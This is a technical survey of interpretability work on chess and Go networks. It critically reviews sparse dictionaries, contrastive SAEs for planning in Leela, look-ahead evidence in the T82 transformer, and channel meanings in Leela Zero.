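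The Maia networks predict the moves that human players of a given strength would make. One of them, Maia-3, has the same basic design as Leela's transformers, with one token per square. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3, and Lin and colleagues cite this earlier work as having found tactical concepts.

In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer help to reproduce the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. Monroe and colleagues used the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

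ŷ₄ = D₄₄ f₄ and ŷ₅ = D₄₅ f₄ + D₅₅ f₅,

where f₄ and f₅ are the feature strengths in the two layers and each D is a table of directions. If both layers add the same information to the stream, one fourth-layer feature can account for both additions. This could reduce duplicates like BT4's three bishop features.

The transcoder has 8,192 features, and Monroe and colleagues set out to label the first 20 from each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so this sample is fairer than a hand-picked one. The published captions describe 38 of the 40. Six of those are labelled "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly interpretable, which leaves 31 of the 38, or about 82 per cent, with a proposed meaning.

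Several of the labels describe threats and tactics:

- a square from which the player's knight can give check
- a square to which a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop
- an enemy knight that the player's bishop pins
- an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank
- an enemy pawn that attacks, or threatens to attack, one of the player's knights or bishops.

Some features combine unrelated patterns. One marks either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn. Another responds either to queenside castling or to tension between pawns on f6 and g7. Monroe and colleagues mention forks as a typical tactical feature, but none of the 38 labels describes a fork.

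Monroe and colleagues labelled each feature from the positions where it is strongest and did not check the labels with rules, so the 82 per cent measures how often a person could think of a name. Their sample is nearly unbiased, but it comes from only two layers, which they chose partly because early tests suggested that these were the easiest to interpret. Lin and colleagues did use rule checks, but on features they had chosen. Applying rules to an unselected set of features would give a better estimate of how many represent tactics.

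*Playing Dumb* works in the opposite direction on Maia-2, an older network in the same series. It starts with 172 chess concepts that a program can detect, including forks, pins and threats to the piece on each square, and looks for SAE features that match them. A piece counts as threatened if it has more attackers than defenders. This definition is precise but crude. A queen attacked by a pawn and defended by a rook doesn't count as threatened, because it has one attacker and one defender.

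The researchers measured how well a feature matches a concept by the probability that the feature is stronger on a random position with the concept than on one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For each concept, they multiplied the strengths of the best-matching features by a chosen factor, rebuilt the activations from the dictionary, and put them back into the network.

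The test used positions where Maia-2 blunders when it imitates weak players but finds the best move when it imitates strong ones. With the network set to imitate players rated below 1200, strengthening the matching features raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent. Random features, tuned by the same procedure, raised it to only 16.3 per cent. Across all the ratings at which the unmodified network still chose the wrong move, the share of moves that failed to deal with the relevant threat or tactic fell from 93.7 to 48.6 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for random features.

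The random control and the large set of positions make this firmer evidence of an effect on play than the BT4 case study. *Playing Dumb* also reports that replacing Maia-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction largely preserves its moves and win predictions, a test missing from the papers on Leela's networks. But the experiment changes features in groups, so it doesn't show what each one means. The SAE also works on an average over the network's tokens, so a feature that matches "the piece on e4 is under threat" has no activation map to confirm the square.

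## How a contrastive dictionary is built

An ordinary dictionary describes one position at a time, which makes a plan hard to see because it unfolds over several moves. For example, White might be able to either bring a knight to a strong square or start a pawn attack. Features of the current position show where the knight and pawns stand, but the two plans differ in the positions they lead to. A contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE) therefore trains on pairs of continuations from the same position, a preferred one and a worse one. It has c-features for what the continuations share and d-features for how they differ.

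The pairing comes from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search tree and looked for directions along which the activations consistently differed. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts. Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept, whereas Poupart trains a single dictionary on all the pairs.

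### From two continuations to two codes

The method starts from a root position s₀. The network plays out a preferred continuation and a worse one, and the researcher takes a position from each at the same depth, s⁺ from the preferred continuation and s⁻ from the worse one. These signs follow the text and formulas of Poupart's paper, but its first diagram reverses them.

The network evaluates the three positions separately. For each square, the dictionary then gets two inputs, which join the square's vector at the root to its vector in one of the later positions:

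h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s⁺)] and h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s⁻)].

The released activations have 128 channels, so each input has 256 numbers, and the first 128 are the same in both inputs. The encoder turns the two inputs into the codes [c⁺; d⁺] and [c⁻; d⁻], and the decoder rebuilds each input from its code. The encoder and decoder are those of an ordinary SAE, and the c and d features differ only in how the loss treats them.

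Besides the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, the loss has a contrastive term:

Σ |cᵢ⁺ − cᵢ⁻| + Σ dⱼ⁺ dⱼ⁻.

The first sum is the L1 distance between the two c-codes, which is zero only if every c-feature has the same strength in both. The second sum adds up the products of each d-feature's two strengths, which gives the L1 norm of the elementwise product. Since strengths are never negative, this sum is zero only if no d-feature is active in both codes.

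Both c-codes would also be equal if the c-features never activated. To prevent this, Poupart also trains the c-features to rebuild the root's vector h(s₀) without the d-features, adding a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for this task. The c-features can do this without raising the contrastive loss, because the root half of the input is the same in both cases.

The last component is a linear probe, which takes a d-code and outputs the probability P(d) that it comes from the preferred continuation. Its loss is

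−log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻)).

With natural logarithms, a probe that outputs 0.5 for both codes has a loss of 1.39. If it outputs 0.8 for the preferred continuation and 0.3 for the worse one, the loss falls to 0.58.

It is unclear whether the probe's loss also changes the dictionary or only trains the probe. The paper introduces it as a way to ensure that the d-features distinguish the continuations, but on his poster Poupart describes the training loss as the ordinary SAE loss plus the contrastive term. This matters because the contrastive term stays the same if every preferred continuation is swapped with its worse partner, so without the probe nothing in the loss depends on which continuation is better.

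The paper doesn't give the relative weights of these terms, or say how many of the 2,048 features belong to each group.

### A small example

Consider one square and two channels. The first channel reads 2 if an own rook stands on the square, and the second reads 3 if an own bishop protects it. Otherwise both read 0. At the root, the rook is there without the bishop's protection. In the preferred continuation, the rook stays and the bishop comes to protect it. In the worse one, the rook leaves and the bishop never arrives. With the root's two channels first, the inputs are

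h⁺ = (2, 0, 2, 3) and h⁻ = (2, 0, 0, 0).

Three features can rebuild both inputs:

| Feature | How the encoder computes its strength | Direction | Strength, preferred | Strength, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁: a rook stood here at the root | First number | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| d₁: the rook has left | First number minus third, or 0 if negative | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| d₂: a bishop protects the square | Fourth number | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |

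The decoder computes

2 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 2, 3) and
2 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, −1, 0) = (2, 0, 0, 0).

Both reconstructions are exact. The direction of c₁ puts a rook in both halves of the input, and d₁ removes it from the second half if the rook has left. The contrastive term is |2 − 2| + 0 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 0. The c-codes add nothing to this term because they are equal, and the d-codes add nothing because they are active on different features.

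If the rook leaves in both continuations, d₁ has a strength of 2 in both codes, and the contrastive term rises to 2 × 2 = 4, although the reconstruction is still exact. Unequal c-codes also increase the loss. If c₁ were the average of the first and third numbers, its strengths in the original pair would be 2 and 1, adding 1.

A feature that is active in both continuations but stronger in one is harder to classify. If its strengths are 5 and 4, the penalty is 20 as a d-feature but only 1 as a c-feature. If they are 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 as a d-feature and 0.4 as a c-feature. A strong concept that becomes slightly stronger in the preferred continuation may therefore be classed as a common feature, even though the plan's purpose is to strengthen it. The method of Schut and colleagues can detect such a concept because it only requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen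 continuation as in the other at every step.

In Poupart's dictionary, the strengths on an average input add up to 26.7, or about 0.36 for each of the 73 active features. A d-feature with this strength in both codes adds only 0.13 to the loss. Yet the contrastive term is 10.7 on both training and validation data, so the codes are far from the ideal separation in the example. Poupart doesn't report how much of the term comes from unequal c-codes and how much from overlapping d-codes.

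Part of the reason must be that the encoder processes each continuation separately. It can't switch off the feature "the rook has left" when the rook has also left in the other continuation, because it has no information about the other continuation. It can only learn features that are seldom active in both, which favours rare features whatever they mean. If the two continuations were independent, a feature active on 10 per cent of inputs would be active on both continuations in a tenth of the cases where it was active on one, while for a feature active on 1 per cent it would be a hundredth. The second sum therefore acts partly as another sparsity penalty.

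### Choosing the continuations

To generate the continuations, Poupart needed a rule for choosing moves. He tried scores of the form

U(a) = α V(a) + β M(a) + γ P(a).

V is the network's value for the position after move a, and P is the move's policy probability. M is based on the network's estimate of how many moves remain. The score resembles the one Leela uses in tree search but omits visit counts, so it needs only the network's raw outputs for the current position and the positions one move ahead.

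He then ran matches between players using these scores and a player using the policy alone. The table shows the results for the four checkpoints, all with a value weight of α = 1.

| Moves left (β) | Policy (γ) | 1893 | 3051 | 4012 | 4238 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.48 | −0.73 | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.67 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
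| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.57 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.72 | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.65 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.55 | −0.43 | −0.36 |

Poupart calls these numbers win rates, but most are negative, so they are presumably average results with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On that scale, −0.78 means that the raw policy took 89 per cent of the points. The raw policy did better in 30 of the 32 comparisons. The two exceptions had narrow margins and involved the two weakest checkpoints, with the policy at full weight in the score. Poupart doesn't give the number of games, and he reports only combinations that he selected after an initial random search, so the small differences may be noise.

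The policy probably does so well because it learned to predict the results of a search. The value-based player looks only one move ahead and compares estimates for perhaps 30 positions. It tends to choose moves whose values the network has overestimated.

Poupart writes that he used the best strategy to build his dataset, which seems to have been the raw policy. The largest subset of lczero-planning's *activations*, with 620,000 rows, has "policy" in its name, which supports this reading. The name also ends in 9, which may refer to the last of the network's ten blocks, counting from zero. If so, the main dictionary may have been trained on activations from that block.

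For the worse continuations, he removed the best move, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and drew a move from them. If the policy gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the second and third become 75 and 25 per cent.

These continuations must vary a great deal in how much worse they are. If the best move is an obvious recapture with a probability of 98 per cent, most alternatives lose a piece, but if the top two moves have 41 and 40 per cent, the second may be just as good. Schut and colleagues can filter out pairs with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between the continuations may then be arbitrary. Poupart describes no such filter, and he doesn't say whether he removed the best move for both players. If he did, the opponent makes mistakes too, and the "worse" continuation may end up better for the player who started it.

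The depth of the later positions also matters. In the released data they lie 10 to 15 plies after the root, although the paper's diagrams show only three. Poupart considers it an open question how deep these positions should be and how many moves the two continuations may share before they diverge. If they diverge late, the boards differ mainly in the consequences of one choice, whereas many unrelated differences can arise over ten plies if they diverge at once.

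### What "planning" means without a search

Schut and colleagues consider it crucial to use both AlphaZero's network and its search, because the two play different roles in choosing a move. Poupart also aims to interpret Leela's network in combination with its search, but his continuations come from the network's own outputs. The policy chooses a move, then evaluates the new position from scratch and chooses the reply, without a search tree linking the moves.

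Such a sequence can still look purposeful, because the policy learned from searches during training. But "planning" here means only that playing the network's higher-ranked moves in sequence leads to different positions than playing its lower-ranked moves, not that the network or the search compared the two outcomes.

The two methods can also put the same move on opposite sides of a pair. Suppose the policy gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, but a full search finds that it forces mate. The method of Schut and colleagues puts the sacrifice in the chosen continuation. Policy rollouts can put it only in the worse one, so the dictionary would be trained on a winning sacrifice as an example of weaker play.

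Calling the d-features planning features raises a further difficulty. If the root activations already contain information about the coming moves, that information is identical in h⁺ and h⁻, and the c-features have to reconstruct it. The d-features mainly describe where the moves led. A plan the network represents before the first move would therefore belong among the c-features, but the method looks for planning concepts among the d-features.

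### Differences that aren't plans

Any difference between the two later positions can satisfy the contrastive loss. Suppose White wins a knight on e5 in the preferred continuation, while in the worse one the knight is still there. A d-feature for "an enemy knight stands here" is then active on e5 in only one of the two codes, so the contrastive loss doesn't penalize it. An ordinary SAE could learn the same feature from single positions. The feature doesn't show how White won the knight or whether White was trying to.

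There are many differences of this kind, since an ordinary move changes two squares and ten plies can change up to 20 in each continuation. One released pair starts from a rook endgame in which White has a b-pawn and Black a c-pawn. Ten plies later, both pawns are gone in one continuation and still on the board in the other. Features for these pawns would fit the loss equally well whether the exchange was planned or incidental. In the worked example, "the rook has left" would likewise cover both a careless retreat and the start of a long manoeuvre.

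Leela's input includes the seven previous positions, so its activations may differ when two continuations reach the same position through different move orders. A d-feature could then reflect the difference in move order alone.

The probe would narrow this loophole if its loss shapes the dictionary, because the d-features would have to help identify the preferred continuation. But a feature for a captured knight would help with that too, since stronger play tends to win material. The worse continuations also come from a player barred from choosing the best move, who will sometimes leave a queen where the opponent can take it. A feature for undefended queens would help the probe identify such continuations without representing any plan.

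Schut and colleagues also start from differences between continuations, but they keep a concept only if examples of it help another AI system improve in similar positions. They then look for concepts containing information that is present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. CSAE training has no comparable selection step, so a feature can enter the d-half of the dictionary without being useful for choosing a move.

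## Whether contrastive features capture planning

D-features can satisfy the contrastive loss without representing plans, so only measurements can show whether they do. Poupart measures how well the two halves of the dictionary separate the continuations, but the paper's evidence about planning is mostly hand-picked examples.

### Telling the continuations apart

If d-features describe what distinguishes the preferred continuation, a simple classifier should tell from a d-code which kind of continuation it came from. It should fail on c-codes, which ought to be the same for both kinds. Poupart trained linear probes on each half of the dictionary and on the two halves together. He also measured how often the features are active and how widely their activity spreads over squares and over continuations, which he calls trajectories. All the figures are for test positions kept out of training.

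| Measure | c-features | d-features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe precision | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
| Probe recall | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| Probe F1 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.578 |
| Features active on under 0.1% of inputs | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Features active on over 10% of inputs | 58 | 119 | 177 |
| Entropy over squares | 2.18 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Entropy over trajectories | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.02 |

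F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If half the inputs come from preferred continuations, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5. Answering "preferred" every time gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than any probe's.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. Given 1,000 preferred inputs and 1,000 worse ones, the d-feature probe would correctly classify 557 of the preferred inputs. Its precision of 0.575 implies that it would also misclassify about 412 of the worse ones as preferred, so it would be right on about 1,145 of the 2,000 inputs, or 57.3 per cent. The same calculation gives 54.0 per cent for the c-features and 58.2 per cent for both halves together, so all three are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

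The paper's text says the probe did better on c-features than on d-features, but its table shows the reverse for precision, recall and F1. The table is more trustworthy because the precision and recall in each row give the F1 listed beside them. It also ranks d-features above c-features, as the method predicts. However, the gap is only about three percentage points of accuracy, and the c-codes contain a little information about the continuation when they should contain none.

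These accuracies hold only if the classes are balanced. Poupart builds his inputs in pairs, which suggests that the classes are balanced, but he doesn't give the proportions. If there were two worse continuations for every preferred one, random guesses of "preferred" would be right only a third of the time, and a precision of 0.575 would be much further above chance.

The set-up also makes a high score unlikely. Each dictionary input covers one square, and the probe apparently works on the same inputs. An empty square on one wing carries little information about the quality of play on the other. Combining squares can improve accuracy. If the predictions from 64 squares were independent and each right 57.3 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Squares on the same board are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but Poupart doesn't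 report a figure for whole boards. Some of the worse continuations may also be barely worse, and no probe could reliably tell those from the better ones.

Without two more probes, it is hard to say whether 57 per cent is a poor result or close to the best possible. A probe on the original activations would show how much information the dictionary loses, and one using only the material on the board would show whether the d-features add anything to knowing who is ahead.

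### Overactive features and lookup tables

All 153 nearly dead features are c-features, while about two thirds of the overactive ones are d-features. Poupart concludes that the c-features are too specific and the d-features too general. This is surprising, because the contrastive loss favours rare d-features. One possible reason is that training penalises c-feature activity twice, because there is an extra sparsity penalty for rebuilding the root position.

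A feature active on more than a tenth of all inputs is active on more than six squares of an average board. A plan to bring a rook to an open file involves only a few squares, and only in some positions. The 119 overactive d-features are therefore poor candidates for specific plans. They account for at least 12 of the 73 features active on an average input.

The features also activate mostly on a few trajectories, especially the c-features. If the entropies use natural logarithms, they match an even spread over about 17 trajectories for c-features and 26 for d-features. If they use base 2, they match about seven and nine. The test set starts from 20,000 boards, so both cases suggest a narrow range. Poupart describes the c-features as a sort of lookup table that has overfitted certain trajectories. Such a feature would recognise one line of play instead of a concept that recurs in many games.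 Part of the difference between c-features and d-features may come from the nearly dead features, which are all c-features and have few activations to spread.

An appendix shows one of these trajectory-specific features on two boards. It is active on almost every square of the first, which is among the 16 boards that activate it most, and inactive on the second, which Poupart chose arbitrarily. A lookup table would behave like this, but so would a feature for some property of the whole position, such as BT4's feature for a high value. Counting the different games among the feature's few hundred strongest activations would help to distinguish the two explanations.

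The dictionary never trained on the test boards, but its features could still have memorised the games they come from. Poupart drew 200,000 training boards from about 20,000 games, an average of ten per game, and doesn't mention keeping the games in the two sets separate. If he didn't separate them, most test boards closely resemble training boards, often with the same pawn structure, and a feature that memorised a game would be active on both. Dividing the data by game would prevent this.

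### A taxonomy of features

Poupart wanted to make 2,048 features easier to explore without using a language model to name them. He used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, that a user can cut near the top for a few broad groups or lower down for many narrow ones. Before clustering, he compressed the data with non-negative matrix factorisation, which McGrath and colleagues had applied to AlphaZero.

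Poupart first clustered the test inputs, once by their c-features and once by their d-features. The two groupings barely agree, as even the best-matching clusters correlate at only about 0.1 on average. This suggests that the two halves of the dictionary contain different information. He then calculated how mixed each cluster was in squares, trajectories, and preferred versus worse continuations.

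The published entropies for whether a continuation is preferred or worse can't be right. They average 2.5 for the c-clusters and 2.9 for the d-clusters, but a quantity with two possible values has an entropy of at most 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2. The paper probably swapped this column with the one for trajectories, where the averages are 0.57 and 0.62. If so, the d-clusters mix preferred and worse continuations slightly more than the c-clusters do, although d-features should separate them better. The difference is small compared with the variation among clusters, and Poupart sees no clear distinction between the two groupings.

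He also clustered the features themselves. Many were outliers, but some formed groups based on their activation patterns. Two features from the same group had decoder directions no more similar than two features from different groups.

The contrastive dictionary may contain few groups of similar directions. Poupart reports that its directions are largely independent of one another, as they are in an ordinary SAE. Sparse training also discourages two features with nearly the same direction from being active together, because one of them could represent most of what both represent.

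The result limits what the taxonomy can show. Features may be active together only because they occur in the same kind of position. A feature for passed pawns and one for active kings could share a branch because both are common in endgames. Two features for the same attacking plan on opposite wings might be far apart in the taxonomy because they are rarely active together.

Poupart publishes the tree but doesn't say which chess ideas its branches represent. He later wrote on his website that it isn't clear how anyone would use the clustering in practice, and that he might remove it from the paper.

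### What the study left out

Poupart claims in his poster that a CSAE can extract "meaningful planning concepts". The paper's main examples are the protection feature and the rook-threat feature. He doesn't say whether either is a d-feature, and one can describe both from a single board without mentioning a plan.

The paper includes no intervention on the network, and the later poster experiment doesn't show whether removing a supposed planning feature disrupts a plan. The paper also lacks a comparison with a dictionary trained on an untrained network. Even random weights pass on information about the pieces, so a probe might detect that a queen has disappeared even if the network has learned nothing about chess. Poupart also trained ordinary SAEs, but he doesn't test whether the contrastive dictionary represents plans better than they do.

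He acknowledges several limits. Training good SAEs proved difficult, and his way of sampling continuations may have biased the results. He also paid little attention to how a feature's heatmap differs between the root board and the later one. He thinks these differences might be more prominent than the single-board patterns he describes, since the architecture is built around pairs of boards.

Poupart presented the work, which he calls a "preliminary study", at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. He writes on his website that a proper benchmark is an essential next step and would answer many of the criticisms, but he left it for future research. No later paper seems to have built such a benchmark or trained a contrastive dictionary on another engine network. The closest successor is the study of BT4 by Lin and colleagues, who cite the CSAE among earlier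 approaches they consider mostly static and local.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Other methods give much stronger evidence that a Leela network represents future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without search. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that T82 solves but a weaker Leela network doesn't. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives mate on h4. If T82 looks ahead, its activations for the starting position should contain information about h4, where the rook lands on the third ply.

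They tested this with activation patching. They changed each puzzle slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the original solution was no longer T82's top move. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the original solution became less likely, the original activations there held information that the move depended on.

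Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the first ply's target as well. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

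They also found an attention head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, that often carries information from the third ply's target square back to the first ply's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third ply, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply from reading that move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, which suggests that T82 also uses these heads to work out what the piece will do after it reaches that square.

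A probe given the first ply's target square predicted the third ply's with 92 per cent accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights. This control shows that the result depends on what T82 learned. Poupart has no such control, and its F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the 92 per cent because the tasks differ.

The researchers chose puzzles that require calculation and kept only those that T82 solved, so the positions are not typical. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. The study also follows only one line of play, so it doesn't show whether T82 compares several.

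### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests on the same network to later moves. He reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, but he counts each side's moves separately, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. On 2,200 puzzles of this length, patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect. A probe predicted that square only slightly better than it did on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can represent.

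The evidence for the fifth ply is stronger but depends on the type of line. Patching its target square has a large effect if the opponent has just captured the piece the player moved and the player's next move goes elsewhere. It has almost no effect if the player's next move captures the piece the opponent just moved. The third ply follows the same pattern, which suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths.

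Cruz also looked for signs that the network weighs lines against each other. From more than four million puzzles, he found 609 in which T82 gave at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves and had a clear continuation after both. Patching the third ply's target square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. However, the published comparisons use groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

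Cruz says his results can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes the stronger claim that such networks learn to search, which means generating several continuations and choosing between them. There is better evidence for the weaker ability to represent one likely continuation.

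### When the network overrides its own solution

A network can represent a winning line and still choose another move. The first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) concentrated on how T82's playing strength and puzzle solving improve from layer to layer. The revised version focuses on "forgotten puzzles", which a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong.

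They collected 8,648 of these and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The third ply's target square was again unusually important. Setting the same L12H12 weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles that T82 solved. The look-ahead therefore seems to work in these positions, even though T82 plays a different move.

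About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent T82 chooses a quiet move instead. This fits the preference for safe play, and Sandmann and colleagues recovered most of the solutions by steering against that preference. On these puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the training objective does not cause the errors. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests only on T82.

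In forgotten puzzles, Poupart's policy rollouts would put a winning sacrifice in the continuation treated as worse. Choosing the preferred continuation by search would avoid most of these errors, because the correct move received the most visits from the training search in 99.4 per cent of these puzzles.

### What a dictionary would have to find

To match the look-ahead results, a dictionary needs a feature that marks a later move in a line before the first move is played. In the knight sacrifice example, this feature should be active on h4 before the knight is sacrificed. In a CSAE, it would be a c-feature.

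One test for planning would be to count how often each feature marks the target square of the third ply across the 22,500 puzzles. A feature for squares where a rook can give check would also mark h4 in the example, so the count has to include squares that allow a check but play no part in the solution. Repeating the count on an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from the piece layout.

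The feature must also affect the choice of the first move. Removing it from h4 should make the knight sacrifice much less likely, while removing an equally strong feature from an unrelated square should have less effect. The average effect of 1.88 is a useful reference, but one feature needn't reach it. Patching replaces everything the network stores on the square, and the dictionary may have split that information among several features. In Cruz's puzzles with two good lines, removing the features for one line should make the other more likely. In forgotten puzzles, the features for the winning line should be active even though the network doesn't play it.

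The altered boards that Jenner and colleagues used might make better training pairs than two continuations ten plies deep, though nobody seems to have tried this. The two boards in each pair differ by a small change that affects which move is best, which leaves far fewer incidental differences that could satisfy the contrastive loss. Some d-features would still represent the changed piece, but others might represent how the change affects the planned line.

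Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced the probability of each of BT4's two highest-rated moves in a position. The overlap, measured as the shared features divided by all the distinct features in the two sets, averaged 7.05 per cent, or about 13 features. It fell to 1.63 per cent when BT4 rated one move clearly higher than the other, and rose to 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square. Random sets of features would overlap by 0.17 per cent.

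This separates common from distinguishing features by their effect on the moves rather than by where they are active, which is closer to the purpose of a CSAE. But a small overlap doesn't by itself show planning, since BT4 computes each move's score from that move's own source and target squares. Lin and colleagues also present one position in which their features recover the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described, along with more of the intermediate steps. They don't report how often this works across a large set of puzzles.

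All of this evidence comes from transformers, whereas Poupart trained his CSAE on a convolutional network. Convolutions can carry information from h4 to g6 only through neighbouring squares, so any trace of a future move may be spread over several squares. Repeating the patching tests on Poupart's network would show whether it represents future moves and, if so, in which squares and layers to look for them with a dictionary.

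## What is known about Go networks

Nobody appears to have published a sparse dictionary trained on a Go network, including KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. The closest evidence comes from Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that plays Go and should not be confused with Leela Chess Zero. Some single channels in its network are readable without a dictionary.

Leela Zero's largest network has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, preferred it to KataGo because Leela Zero's input contains little more than the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to move. KataGo's input already includes liberties and some facts about ladders, so finding these inside its network would not be surprising.

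### Why a channel can keep its meaning

Each block in Leela Zero computes

h′ = ReLU(h + f(h)),

where h is the running representation and f stands for the block's convolutions. The ReLU comes after the addition, so no channel is negative at the end of a block. If a channel reads 3 on some point, it stays at 3 through every block that adds nothing to it. A block can reset it to zero by adding −3 or any lower number. Du saw both patterns. Most channels persist for many layers, but some reset partway through the network and then take on a different role.

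The ReLU also distinguishes channels from other directions. In a transformer, the running representation is h + f(h), with no ReLU applied to the sum. In principle, one could apply the same rotation to all its vectors, adjust the weights that read and write them, and get the same outputs, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a channel. A ReLU rules out such rotations because it acts on each channel separately. For example, it changes (1, −1) to (1, 0), but if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The channels therefore form a preferred basis, a set of directions that there is some reason to expect concepts to line up with. Channels can still have mixed meanings, which also occur in language-model neurons that have a ReLU.

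Leela's convolutional chess networks have the ReLU in the same place, so the argument also applies to the network Poupart studied. The encyclopedia article *KataGo* describes KataGo's convolutional networks as pre-activation networks, which instead apply the ReLU to what each block reads from the running sum, not to the sum itself. Adding a large negative number therefore doesn't reset a channel, but some preference for channels should remain because each block still reads them through a ReLU.

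Du tested whether channels keep the same meaning from block to block by feeding the activations after each block into the policy head. This is similar to the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to its intermediate activations. If the channels had changed meaning, the result would have been noise. Instead, the outline of the board was recognisable after the first block, and the best moves stood out by about layer 10 on the two boards she shows. But the output was still noisy and didn't closely resemble the final policy until after layer 30.

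The policy head is simple enough that its output can be traced back to individual channels. It reduces the 256 channels to two numbers per point, and channel 166 contributes most to one of them. This channel resembles the policy, and even after the first block it is active only on empty points.

Channel 24 also resembles the policy, but shifted down by one row. This leaves the top row free for information about passing, which concerns the whole board. The weights for passing also give unusual importance to the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that a board with many likely moves in that row would have a higher probability of passing than the same board in its other three rotations. The probability was two to three times as high, although the rules treat all four boards as equivalent.

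The value head gets its information from checkerboard patterns, with evidence for a win and for a loss on alternating points. Du has no explanation for them. Encodings like these would make a dictionary's heatmaps hard to interpret. A feature based on channel 24 would mark the point below a good move, and a feature for who is winning might cover the board in a checkerboard unrelated to the stones there.

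### A channel for ladders

A ladder is a forced chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group of stones to one liberty and the defender adds a stone to gain a second. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The ladder breaker may be far from where the ladder starts, so the network has to carry information across the board to choose the first move well.

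Du made 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker. The average log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 per cent. She then used activation patching, copying activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the matching boards without one, and measured the effect as

(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without).

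An effect of 100 per cent means that the replaced activations account for the entire difference.

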